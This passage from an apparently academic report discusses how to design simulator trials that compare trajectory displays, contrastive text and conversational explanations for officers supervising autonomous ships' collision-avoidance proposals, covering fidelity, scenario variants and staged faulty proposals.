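A condition with no information about the plan is unrealistic whenever the supervisor has to approve a particular manoeuvre. Any explanation would look valuable by comparison, because it would also tell officers what the ship was about to do. Winikoff avoided this problem because even the group without explanations knew what the system had done. That group resembles officers with a trajectory display. It is a demanding comparison, which may be one reason explanations showed no clear benefit.

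A no-information baseline makes sense when it matches current practice. Some autonomous ships might carry out routine manoeuvres without the supervisor's approval and raise an alarm only when they need help. If the supervisor would otherwise have just the alarm and the ordinary radar picture, a trial can reasonably test whether showing the plan is worthwhile at all. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) included a silent robot in an online experiment with 72 people, alongside robots that shared what they were doing, explained why, or adapted their communication. People can work with a silent robot by watching what it does, but an officer approving a turn has to decide before the ship starts to turn.

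### Adding one layer at a time

The simplest design adds one element at a time to the baseline. One group has the display, another has the display and contrastive text, and a third has both and a chat window. Suppose the groups make the right decision in 70%, 76% and 78% of encounters. The text has then added six percentage points, and the chat window has added two more for officers who already had the text.

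This suits a company deciding whether to build the next feature. It doesn't show what the chat window would have achieved without the text, which may already have answered the most obvious questions. The third group also has the most crowded screen. According to *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review that includes 20 papers on explainability, some studies found that explanations, particularly several types at once, increased cognitive load or slowed people down. If the third group did worse than the second, the cause might be the chat window itself or the crowded screen.

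Explanation layers can differ in kind as well as amount. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, ask separately which level of situation awareness a visual explanation should support and whether it should be prescriptive or descriptive. On a ship, a prescriptive layer might mark the course to take, while a descriptive one might mark where other vessels will be. An experimenter who adds a prescriptive layer to a descriptive one changes both the amount of information and its purpose.

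### Keeping the evidence constant

To test whether dialogue itself helps, experimenters need to give both groups access to the same facts. They decide in advance which facts are available in each encounter: the vessels detected, their predicted paths, and the costs the planner assigns to its proposal and the alternatives. One group finds these facts in panels and menus, and the other gets them by asking. The chat software must refuse any question that goes beyond these facts.

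For the planner that Jose and colleagues use, a table of all seven costs for seven routes (the proposal, the original route and five alternatives, one with each of their five features) contains 49 values. Officers won't read all of them in either condition, so the two groups may see different facts even with equal access. The software should record which panels each officer opens and which answers they receive.

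A stricter version pairs the officers so that one asks questions freely and the other, who cannot ask, automatically receives the same answers at the same points in the encounter. Any difference between them should then come from asking rather than from the information. This works only until one of them changes course, because the traffic then develops differently and the answers no longer fit the second officer's situation. Answers to someone else's questions may also seem disjointed, which would make asking look more valuable than it is.

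### Crossing content with interaction

A crossed design varies two things and pairs every version of one with every version of the other. The invented figures below show the percentage of correct decisions in a trial where all four groups also have the trajectory display.

| Information available | Text panel | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cost difference only | 72 | 71 |
| All cost differences | 74 | 82 |

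A trial that compared only a brief text panel (72%) with a fully informed chat window (82%) would misleadingly suggest that conversation improved decisions by ten points. The other two groups show that dialogue made decisions slightly worse when the information was brief. The extra information added two points in a panel and eleven in dialogue, so dialogue was useful mainly for finding things in a large body of information. The nine-point difference between those gains is an interaction effect, which takes considerably more officers to estimate than a simple difference between two groups.

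An explanation's effect can also depend on what else people know. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) tested combinations of explanation support and information about a robot's policy, the rules it uses to choose its actions. When only an explanation of the policy was available, people trusted a robot with a decision-tree explanation more than one without such support. Ratings of workload and team fluency did not differ.

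*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) used a larger crossed design to study how people misread explanations. Its example was an AI model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One kind of explanation charted how much each factor had contributed to an applicant's score, and the other used curves to show how the score would change if one factor changed and the rest stayed the same.

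In interviews, nine people without machine learning training generally understood what these explanations showed, but also drew conclusions that the explanations could not support. All nine, for example, tried to work out from the curves which factors had mattered most. Giving them a dashboard with several explanations, or a chatbot that found the explanation matching their question, did not reliably correct these mistakes.

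Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question that the explanation on screen cannot answer, the chatbot says why and then shows another explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 participants in six groups. For each kind of explanation, one group had the explanation and a short note on what it communicates, another had a chatbot that only pointed out the limits, and a third had the full Navigator. Participants in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

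Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation on screen did not answer six of the questions, so the right response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Accuracy | Explanation only | Chatbot pointing out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, contribution chart | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| All questions, curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
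| Unanswerable questions, contribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions, curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Participants may have learned from the chatbot that "cannot tell" was often the right response. That can't fully explain the improvement, because the full Navigator also raised accuracy on answerable questions, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the contribution chart.

The gains are large, but conversation may not have caused them. The groups with only an explanation took an average of 10.1 minutes to complete the study, against 15.7 for those with the limited chatbot and 16.2 for those with the full Navigator. The chatbot groups therefore had more information and more practice as well as a conversation. The comparison between the two chatbots is better controlled, since both involved dialogue and took about the same time. The full Navigator added further explanations,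 so the study's best-controlled gain came from content. No group received the same information on an ordinary page, so a well-written page might have worked as well.

Officers could make the same kind of mistake if they took a figure for the passing distance as proof that a turn is safe. A maritime trial could use similar questions to check whether officers know what an explanation leaves out. But Xuan and colleagues tested what people remembered after a conversation, whereas a supervising officer has to decide during one.

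Simulators are better suited to studying that situation. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) uses a dynamic simulator to study how explanation type affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring these together makes sense because an explanation type can do well on one and poorly on another. In Winikoff's survey, for instance, contrastive explanations increased trust, but people did not consistently prefer them.

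### Automatic explanations and explanations on request

Jose and colleagues suggested providing explanations on request. This keeps the screen clear in easy encounters, but an officer who has missed a problem has no reason to request an explanation. A trial can test this by giving two groups the same contrastive text, which one group sees automatically and the other sees by pressing a button.

The analysis should compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including officers who never press the button to open the explanation. Suppose reading the explanation raises the share of faulty proposals that officers decline from 50% to 70%, but only three in ten officers open it. The group as a whole then declines 56%. The group figure is the one that matters for safety, because a real supervisor may not open the explanation either. If the trial records who opened it, researchers can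 tell whether the explanation was poor or officers didn't read it.

Comparing officers who opened the text with those who didn't would be misleading. People look for explanations when they are unsure, so those who open the text will tend to face harder encounters or be less confident. They might make more mistakes than the others even if the text helped them.

### Checks before the trial

The explanations have to accurately reflect how the planner chose. One way to check a reason is to remove the factor it cites and run the planner again. In the invented example from the previous section, the starboard turn had a total cost of 14 and the port turn 51, of which 40 was for breaching the COLREGs. Without the COLREGs cost, the port turn's total falls to 11 and the planner would choose it, so the traffic rules determined the choice. If the planner had still chosen starboard, the reason would have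 been true but not decisive.

Explanations of faulty proposals need particular care because they must contain the planner's mistake. A researcher who writes the text by hand may unintentionally hint at the fault, and the chat software can reveal it more directly. If the language model gets its description of the traffic from the simulator, which includes the fishing boat, it can tell the officer about a vessel that the planner never detected. The officer will then decline the turn because of information that no real system would have had. The language model should therefore have access only to the planner's picture of the traffic.

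The research team should also put equal effort into each condition. A chat window that engineers have refined for months will probably beat a text panel that someone wrote in an afternoon, whichever type of explanation is better. The team should test each version in the same number of pilot sessions with officers and finalise every version on the same date. Training is harder to equalise, since asking good questions takes more practice than reading a panel. The team can reasonably train each group until it can use its interface competently, and report how long this took.

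The foils should be alternatives that officers would consider. Winikoff attributes one of his results to a poor foil. A robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it. The explanation therefore mentioned the spatula but not that the first side was cooked, and participants preferred the full explanation. The contrastive one would not have helped someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment.

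For a ship trial, researchers can show each encounter to officers who won't take part, stop the recording before the system makes its proposal, and ask what they would do and what else they would consider. If most of them would turn 30 degrees to starboard, the explanation should address why the system proposes only 12. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the foil themselves. That would better match the foil to the alternative each user has in mind, but it would turn the contrastive condition into a simple form of conversation, so a trial comparing contrastive and conversational explanations should fix the foils beforehand.

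The language model needs to stay the same throughout the trial. Recruiting professional officers can take months, and the provider of an online model may update or withdraw it in that time. Officers in the first and last sessions would then have used different systems under the same name. Researchers should fix and report the exact version, its instructions and settings, and the tools it can call. They can also ask the system the same questions before the first session and after the last, and check the answers against the planner's calculations. Running a model on their own computers prevents unannounced changes, but limits the choice to models whose developers allow this.

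A fixed model is somewhat artificial. The National Academies committee expects AI systems to change over time and sees explanations partly as a way to make up for gaps in users' understanding as this happens. Neither a trial with a fixed version nor one in which the version changes unnoticed can test that benefit.

### Is equal information fair to conversation?

A supporter of conversational explanation could object that these controls remove its main advantage. A panel has room for only a few facts, while chat software can report any of the 49 cost values, run a new calculation or discuss a manoeuvre that nobody foresaw. If the software must withhold anything the panels don't show, the trial tests a deliberately weakened version of it. Adding all the information to the panels would instead be unfair to them, because they would become too crowded for anyone to install.

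The objection is right for a shipping company choosing between two finished interfaces. The company should compare them as they would work at sea, with all their differences in content, length and timing. If the chat window leads to better decisions, the company doesn't need to know which feature was responsible. But the result applies only to those two products, so it can't support the general claim that conversation is better than contrastive text. It also gives a designer little idea of what to keep in the next version.

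Whether officers decide better with a chat window than with contrastive text, and whether having to ask questions itself improves their decisions, need separate trials. Since officers are scarce, it makes sense to compare the finished interfaces first. If the chat window does no better than contrastive text, the company can choose the text, which is simpler to build and check. If the chat window does better, the company can check its records for the questions officers asked before declining faulty proposals. The next trial can put the answers to those questions in a panel and test whether officers still decide better when they have to ask.

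## How realistic the simulator must be

Matching the explanation conditions makes a comparison fair, but the trial team must also decide where officers will use the explanations. Jose and colleagues asked for high-fidelity simulators, though a simulator can be realistic in one respect and crude in another.

### Physical, functional and psychological fidelity

- **Physical fidelity** is how closely the simulator matches the look and equipment of the real workplace, such as the consoles, the chart displays and the view outside.
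- **Functional fidelity** is how closely the system responds as the real one would. When the officer alters course, the ship should turn at a realistic rate, and the planner and its explanations should take account of the new situation.
- **Psychological fidelity** is how closely the task makes the same demands on attention and judgement. The officer should have limited time, incomplete information and other work to do.

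A trial could use a complete replica of a ship's bridge, with screens that play a recorded video of the head-on encounter. The system proposes its 12-degree turn to starboard. If an officer declines the turn as too small and reaches for the controls, the recording still shows the ship turning 12 degrees. This simulator has high physical fidelity but almost no functional fidelity. Its psychological fidelity also suffers, because officers soon learn that their actions have no effect.

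Another trial uses an ordinary desktop computer with a radar picture, a chart and controls for course and speed. When the ships are three nautical miles apart, an officer can decline the proposed 12-degree turn and turn 30 degrees instead. This gives a closest point of approach of about 0.8 nautical miles, compared with 0.3 for approving the 12-degree turn at the same moment. The researchers can record what the officer decided, how long it took and how much room was left.

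The desktop simulator is usually the better test of an explanation, because it shows whether the explanation led to a better outcome. It is also fairer to conversational explanations. An officer who asks "what about 20 degrees?" needs an answer calculated from the ships' current positions, whereas a recording allows only answers that someone prepared for that moment.

The replica bridge's one advantage is the view. If the system has missed a fishing boat, an officer at sea might see it through the window. On a desktop that shows neither the boat nor its radar echo, the officer cannot catch the error and can only decide whether to trust the explanation. A simulator therefore has to include whatever an officer would use to check a proposal, even if the rest is plain. The desktop could show a camera picture of the sea ahead.

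Research on nuclear control rooms suggests that a simple simulator can place realistic mental demands on its users. *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three experiments in which students and experts worked with touchscreen or desktop versions of a control room. The students had simplified tasks and displays, and the demands on them were comparable to those on the experts. However, a student may work as hard as a deck officer but lack the judgement to see that a particular turn is a bad idea, so the result supports the use of simpler equipment more than the use of students to test explanations.

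How realistic a simulator must be also depends on which part of the system is being tested. According to *Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks*, training simulators look realistic to human navigators but may not be realistic enough to test software that detects and classifies objects. A trial of explanations can avoid this problem by giving the planner the ships' positions directly. The researchers can then simulate a detection failure by leaving out one ship's position.

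### From still images to a remote operations centre

Simulators range from pictures on a page to a working control room. Each setting in the table lets the officer do more than the setting above it.

| Setting | What the officer can do | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | Study the display and answer questions | Whether officers understand the plan and the reasons for it |
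| Recorded video | Watch the encounter develop, then accept or decline | The decision, and how long it takes if the video has no pause button |
| Interactive desktop | Take over, and question a live planner | When officers take over, what they do and how far off the ships pass |
| Full-mission simulator | Use all the bridge equipment, look outside and call other ships | How officers divide their attention and check a proposal during a realistic watch |
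| Remote operations centre | Supervise several ships through cameras and data links | Which ship gets attention, and how well officers cope with interruptions |

The simpler settings are good enough for questions about comprehension. In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, 34 navigators interpreted information from a collision avoidance system. A task like this can show whether an officer has understood a plan, but not whether the officer would have looked at it in time while also steering clear of a ferry.

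Video adds movement and can add time pressure, although the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study could pause theirs. Moving from video to an interactive desktop simulator matters most for comparing explanations, because participants then take actions that have consequences instead of only stating preferences.

A full-mission simulator adds competing tasks and sources of information. In Jose and colleagues' study, some officers wanted to communicate with other vessels. On a full bridge, they could have called by radio, and a member of the research team could have answered. The call would have taken time and might have changed their minds, and a trial without a radio would miss both effects.

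Autonomous systems can also be evaluated on a real ship. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes an evaluation of a camera system that detects and identifies nearby objects. An assessor from Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, joined the crew of a container ship for a voyage of 828 nautical miles in the Mediterranean. The evaluation combined measures of detection accuracy with the crew's feedback. A real voyage is the most realistic setting, but it is poorly suited to comparing explanations, because researchers cannot responsibly stage a dangerous proposal from an autonomous system at sea or repeat the same encounter for each officer.

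### Supervising eight ships from one bridge

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, used a full-mission simulator to study supervision from shore. The participants were seven senior-year deck officer students, each with at least two years' experience at sea. The researchers told them that they were supervising eight ships from a remote operations centre and knew where the ships were, but not the details of each one's situation. When a ship needed a navigator to verify its plan, the participant went to its bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the manoeuvre had to begin.

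The bridge had a 120-degree outside view, radar, steering and engine controls, and two electronic chart displays. One display showed the proposed route as a dotted red line, without an explanation. An experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance, and the autopilot followed them unless the participant took over. The participants did not know that the system was a mock-up. Each completed eight scenarios based on real traffic in a Norwegian fjord. In four of them, the proposed route was suboptimal, though it would not have caused a collision.

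Afterwards the participants marked their opinions on scales that the researchers converted to percentages. They rated the system's trustworthiness at 58% on average and their understanding of its reasoning at 59%, but their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44%. They rated the importance of understanding its reasoning at 87%.

In interviews, five of the seven participants said that proposals were much harder to understand when the system had to account for more than one ship. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. Participants thought the system intended to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The route actually passed astern of the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The red line showed where own ship would go but not where the others would be when it got there. All seven asked for a way to fast-forward the situation to see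 the outcome.

The same research group has developed this arrangement into a general method for testing supervisors. Every officer faces identical traffic until they take over, so researchers can compare people, or run the same scenarios with different interfaces. They check each takeover against the judgement of independent experts. When the group tried the method with seven navigators and eight scenarios, one navigator took over in seven scenarios and another in two. Those who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others.

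In one scenario, five of the seven navigators took over although the experts saw no need. Two of these takeovers led to a close encounter with another ship, but the navigators did not notice and believed they had handled the situation well. If the simulator had recorded only that they declined the proposal, the researchers would not have learned that the decision created a new danger.

The trials also lacked functional fidelity in one respect. Several navigators who took over unnecessarily said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre sooner. They could not tell the system to start, so they could act promptly only by taking the controls, which counted as an error. A real interface could well have an "approve now" button, and a trial without one would make officers appear to distrust proposals they agreed with.

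A bridge simulator has the wrong kind of realism for a supervisor ashore. It gives a wide outside view, whereas a control room may have only a few camera pictures, and video from a ship can arrive late or break up. The participants in Madsen and colleagues' study were told about eight ships but had to deal with only one at a time, and walking onto a bridge made it obvious which one.

The missing ships could matter a great deal. If each of eight ships needs five minutes of attention per hour, at times unrelated to the others, then while the supervisor is dealing with one ship, there is about a 46% chance at any moment that at least one of the other seven also needs attention. A supervisor with one ship has time to read an explanation for 40 seconds, but that may be too long when another ship is waiting. The supervisor may also mistake one ship for another. A plain room with eight camera feeds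 and a queue of alerts could reproduce these problems better than a full bridge.

### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

The nuclear industry has studied transparency in realistic simulators for longer than shipping has. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, the nuclear counterpart of a full-mission bridge simulator. Transparency improved human performance in two of the experiments but not in the third.

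The two successful experiments made component-level automation visible, that is, the many small devices that each do a narrow job. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists the main kinds. Interlocks block certain actions in safety-critical situations, and controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations and protections keep the plant within preset values, while programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence. Operators who can't see these devices working may not know why a valve won't open.

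In the third experiment, automation took control of the plant and ran procedures that operators normally carry out. Dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

The third experiment appears to have been run in 2009 at HAMMLAB, a laboratory in Halden, Norway. IFE, the institute that runs HAMMLAB, says it has three full-scope nuclear simulators. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power while the crew dealt with system failures. A talk by Jamieson, printed in Johnsen (2011), *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, describes what seems to be the same system, which paused when it met a problem and resumed when an operator had solved it and pressed "Continue".

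Crews with this automation performed their tasks about as well overall as crews without it, but were worse at detecting problems. The displays increased their trust, and they generally liked the design, but they were unsure what to do when the automation paused and wanted more control over it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the 2009 experiment as evidence that showing operators the inner workings of automation can overload them and distract them from their main tasks.

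A collision avoidance system is more like the procedure automation than like an interlock, because it chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The failed replication is therefore the more relevant result for ships, and it gives reason to doubt that good results with simple alarms and controllers will extend to a system that plans its actions.

However, the 2009 experiment doesn't establish that agents gain nothing from transparency. It also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios, and the crews were unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant. Any of these could have hidden a benefit. The displays may also have shown the wrong things, since they left operators unsure what to do when the automation needed help. A ship trial would test a different kind of help, in which operators get reasons for a particular choice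 and time to consider them.

Skraaning and colleagues conclude that designers have no known analytical method that can replace realistic testing. They reached this conclusion after reviewing experiments on a widely used military model of transparency, which found inconsistent gains in task performance and mostly weak or no effects on situation awareness.

### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator has absolute validity if its figures match those from real work, and relative validity if the conditions rank in the same order in both. For example, officers in a simulator might decline 75% of faulty proposals with contrastive text and 60% with the trajectory display alone. At sea the figures might be 55% and 40%, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong and watch for it. The simulator would then have poor absolute validity, since both its figures are 20 points too high,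 but good relative validity, since officers still decline more faulty proposals with the text.

A comparison of explanation types mainly needs relative validity. Officers in every condition know that they are in a trial, and if this makes them all equally alert, the effect cancels out when researchers compare the groups. A regulator who wants to know whether supervisors catch enough faulty proposals needs the real percentage, which is far harder to obtain. A shipping company needs the ranking and a rough idea of the size of the difference, because a gain of one percentage point may not justify the cost of a chat system.

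Relative validity fails when the simulator favours one condition over another. In a quiet room with one ship to watch, officers might make the right decision in 78% of encounters with a chat window and 74% with contrastive text. With the radio busy and a second ship converging, typing questions may become impractical, and the figures could fall to 64% with the chat window and 70% with contrastive text. If the company had tested only in the quiet room, it would then have bought the wrong interface.

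This suggests spending money on realism in whatever could help or hinder one explanation type more than another, such as deadlines, noise, competing tasks and the other places an officer needs to look. A replica of the captain's chair is unlikely to change how the explanation types rank. The encounters also have to be hard enough, because the explanation types can't be ranked if officers in every condition get 98% of the encounters right.

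Evidence on whether results carry over from simple settings to realistic ones is mixed. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, supported three large experiments with novices on control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale, full-scope simulator. It reports that the simulator study further validated the earlier results. A former licensed operator on the research team helped keep the experiments comparable by taking a crew role. A maritime team could similarly have the same person answer the radio in every setting.

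Jamieson and Skraaning tested a prediction, drawn mainly from earlier research, that more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. In one full-scope simulator experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after failures, on situation awareness or on workload. The results of a second experiment didn't fit the prediction either. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) judge the evidence for the prediction to be weak in complex work.

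Critics can reply that realistic experiments miss effects because their scenarios vary so much. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that similar experiments in the same laboratory had found the effects they expected. This is only partly convincing, because experiments that can detect large effects may still miss moderate ones. A null result in a realistic simulator is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and so is a clear result in a simple simulator.

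### What fidelity costs

The main drawback of realism is the time it takes. If an encounter lasts 15 minutes, and resetting the simulator and answering questions takes another ten, an officer needs three hours and 20 minutes to complete eight encounters. The same officer could judge 200 still images in that time, at one a minute. One bridge simulator that tests two officers a day needs 20 working days to test 40, while ten desktop computers, each running two sessions a day, need two. Realistic trials therefore tend to have few participants, which makes small differences between explanation types harder to detect.

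Idaho National Laboratory's *HUNTER3 User Guide* (2024) describes Rancor, a simplified nuclear plant simulator that the laboratory linked to its software tools for prototyping control-room displays. The purpose was to collect human performance data more easily than full-scope training simulators allow.

Scarce simulator time also encourages researchers to put several questions into one experiment, as happened in 2009. Realism can reduce experimental control too. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 experiment whose designers had deliberately let the level of automation vary with the scenario, because the two are linked in real plants. Three experts had classified six scenarios by their level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to verify this from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done, they could get almost any classification, depending on how they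 calculated it. The scenarios were realistic, but nobody could say with confidence what had caused the differences between them.

A ship trial would have the same problem if contrastive text appeared only in crowded encounters, where designers think it is most useful. Officers might then do worse with the text simply because the traffic was harder. The trial has to show each encounter with every explanation type, even where the pairing is less natural.

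The most economical plan is to divide the work between settings. Still images are a cheap way to find wording that officers misread. An interactive desktop suits the main comparison because it allows takeovers and enough officers can take part. The team can then test the two best explanation types on some of the same encounters in a full-mission simulator, or in a mock-up of a remote operations centre if the supervisors will work ashore. A small final trial can reveal only a large change in the ranking, but the team can also watch how officers use the explanations. If officers stop asking questions as soon as a second ship needs attention, the advantage that conversational explanations had on the desktop will probably not last at sea.

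## Choosing scenarios and defining the right response

Even with a realistic simulator, a trial can compare explanation types only on the encounters it includes. The team has to choose those encounters, decide when the system's proposal will be wrong, and establish what a competent officer should do in each encounter.

### What to vary

Five features of an encounter affect how hard it is to supervise:

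- The encounter type determines who gives way. If another motor vessel crosses from port, own ship normally stands on, so the officer has to judge a proposal to do nothing.
- With more vessels, a manoeuvre that clears one ship is more likely to bring own ship close to another.
- The time available can vary enormously. In the Norwegian bridge-simulator trials described earlier, navigators had one to two minutes before the system acted, while other systems make suggestions more than 20 minutes before the closest point of approach.
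- Ship handling determines how much a late decision costs. A small boat can still turn away at a distance where a loaded tanker cannot.
- Visibility changes the rules as well as the view. When fog hides two ships from each other, the COLREGs no longer make either of them the stand-on vessel.

Four encounter types, three numbers of vessels and two versions of each of the three remaining features make 96 combinations. At 25 minutes each, one officer would need 40 hours to finish them all. A team comparing explanation types should mainly vary the number of vessels and the time available, because these are the most likely to change which explanation type works best. It can use one ship in clear weather throughout, as long as it limits its claims to those conditions.

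In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) made similar choices in studying 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them students. The navigators sailed with and without Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), Wärtsilä software that suggests changes of course or speed. Experts built three scenarios, each with three ships, calm weather and good visibility. Each lasted 20 to 25 minutes and had to be manageable for one officer. The navigators agreed with AIM most of the time, which Aylward and colleagues thought made sense in such simple traffic. Comparing explanations requires harder encounters than these.

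No navigator met the same scenario both with and without AIM, so nobody could reuse a remembered solution. But because of cancellations, the scenario set near the island of Anholt accounted for 12 of the 30 trials without AIM and only 9 of the 33 with it. This imbalance hardly matters in a study based on interviews, but it could distort the results of a trial that counts correct decisions. Suppose navigators decide correctly in 90% of the Anholt trials and 60% of the others, with or without AIM. The average would be 72% without AIM and 68% with it, so the software would appear to make their decisions worse.

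Differences in difficulty can be much larger than this. In the Norwegian trials, all seven navigators made the right decision in one scenario and only two did in another. Each encounter therefore has to appear equally often with each explanation type. The team should also pilot the encounters instead of guessing their difficulty from the number of ships.

### Matched variants

Because experts are scarce, it helps if each officer works with every explanation type. An officer who sees the same encounter three times will remember the answer, so the team needs three variants that look different but pose the same problem.

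Air traffic researchers often rotate the traffic on the screen to keep controllers from recognising scenarios. In *Preventing Scenario Recognition in Human-in-the-Loop Air Traffic Control Research*, De Rooij, Borst and colleagues (2023) found 20 studies that described how they prevented recognition, and 15 of them used rotation. Others mirrored the traffic, changed the aircraft's call signs, moved conflicts to a different time or changed the order of the scenarios.

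Mirroring a scenario doesn't work at sea, because it changes the right response. A motor vessel crossing from starboard, to which own ship must give way, becomes one crossing from port, which must give way to own ship. Rotation keeps the same rules in force but may disguise the scenario very little. Turning the whole scene so that own ship heads west instead of north leaves the other ships in the same places, both from the bridge windows and on a radar picture with the ship's heading at the top.

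A better method is to change the other ship's bearing from own ship while keeping the distance and the time to collision constant. Suppose own ship is making 12 knots and another ship is six nautical miles away, 45 degrees off the starboard bow. If the other ship crosses at about 13 knots on the right course, the two will collide in 20 minutes. In a second variant, it is 55 degrees off the bow and makes about 15 knots. The ships are still six miles and 20 minutes from collision, and own ship must still give way, but every display looks different. The team can also change the ship names and the coastline. It must then rerun the planner, because the same turn will not produce exactly the same passing distance.

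Even careful variants of a scenario may affect where people look. De Rooij and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten professional controllers, who saw five static scenarios three times each, rotated or mirrored, with dummy scenarios in between. Some controllers noticed that certain conflicts recurred, but none realised that whole scenarios had been repeated. However, even the two most consistent controllers looked first at the same aircraft in all three versions of only three scenarios, and the two least consistent did so in none. The experiment included no unaltered repeats, so some of this variation might have occurred without rotation or mirroring. In a ship trial, pairing every variant with every explanation type is a sensible precaution, in case one variant draws attention to the danger sooner.

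Officers can recognize a repeated trick even when the names and bearings change. After one encounter with an undetected fishing boat, an officer will look for fishing boats in all the others. Some of the sound encounters should therefore include fishing boats that the system has detected.

### Why some proposals must be faulty

If every proposal in a trial is sound, an officer who approves everything without looking gets a perfect score, so the trial will favour whichever explanation is most persuasive. Suppose an explanation raises approvals from 85% to 95%, regardless of whether the proposals are sound. With only sound proposals, correct decisions also rise from 85% to 95%. With equal numbers of sound and faulty proposals, correct decisions on the faulty ones fall from 15% to 5%, and the overall figure stays at 50%.

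The kind of fault matters too, because each explanation type can expose some faults and not others.

| Fault | Trajectory display | Contrastive explanation | Conversational explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vessel | Visible if the display marks every detected vessel | Not visible | Visible if the officer asks about that vessel |
| Wrong prediction | Visible if the display draws other ships' predicted paths | Usually hidden, because the passing distance depends on the same prediction | Visible if the officer asks what the other ship is expected to do |
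| Misapplied rule | Visible if the display labels vessels and encounters | Visible if the reason given is that rule | Visible if the officer asks which rule applies |
| Badly weighted objective | Partly visible, as a small passing distance for example | Partly visible if the text names the objective with too much weight | Visible if the officer asks how the options compare |

Wrong predictions are at least as easy to stage as missed vessels, such as the undetected fishing boat in earlier examples. AIM, for instance, assumes that other ships will keep their course and speed, which a ferry about to turn into port will not do. On a trajectory display, the ferry's predicted path runs straight past the harbour, and an officer who knows the route can see the mistake. A contrastive explanation gives a passing distance calculated from that same path, so the distance looks normal. With a conversational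 explanation, the officer could ask what would happen if the ferry turned, provided the planner can recalculate with a different prediction. Assuming that every ship follows the rules is no safer. In one of the Norwegian scenarios, which came from real traffic, a ferry that should have stood on gave way to a larger cruise ship.

For a misapplied rule, suppose a trawler approaches from port while fishing. Own ship, a motor vessel, has to keep out of its way, but the system treats the trawler as an ordinary motor vessel and proposes to hold course. The contrastive text might then state that a turn to starboard would breach Rule 17, which requires the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed. An officer who can see the trawler's fishing signals knows that own ship isn't the stand-on vessel. But the text mentions the rule, and so reveals the error, only when the COLREGs cost differs more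 between the two options than any other cost does.

A badly weighted objective could keep the planner too close to its route. In the head-on encounter described earlier, it might propose a turn of 5 degrees, which passes the other ship at about 0.3 nautical miles, when a turn of 20 degrees would pass at 1.0. The reason given in a text comparison of the two could be that the smaller turn stays 15 degrees closer to the planned course. This is a poor reason for passing so close, but the text omits anything on which the proposal does worse, so the officer has to get the passing distance from the display.

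The mix of faults can therefore determine which explanation type performs best. Suppose contrastive text raises the share of misapplied rules that officers catch from 40% to 80%, but lowers the share of missed vessels they catch from 60% to 50%. In a trial with three misapplied rules for every missed vessel, officers catch 72.5% of the faults with the text and 45% without it. If the proportions are reversed, the figures are 57.5% and 55%. Researchers should report each fault type separately and, if they also give an overall figure, base the mix on how often each fault occurs in the real system.

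One way to learn how the autonomous system fails is to search for failures automatically. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes a test system with a scenario generator meant to find traffic that the navigation software handles badly. Faults found this way are convincing, and the explanations contain the planner's own mistake, so nobody has to write it in. But these faults will probably cluster in difficult traffic, and researchers then couldn't tell whether officers missed the fault or were overwhelmed.

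Staged faults avoid this because the team can put them in both easy and hard encounters. The team can also pair each fault with a matching scenario in which the system's proposal is correct. For example, the system might miss a fishing boat and propose a turn towards it, while in the matching scenario there is no boat and the same turn is safe. Officers see the same proposal and explanation in both, so they can tell the scenarios apart only by checking the traffic.

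### Sound but surprising proposals

Some officers will decline any proposal that differs from what they would have done, and may catch many faults this way without understanding the system. To identify these officers, a trial needs sound proposals that few officers would have chosen. Explanations should be especially useful for these proposals, because a good reason could correct the officer's mistaken first reaction.

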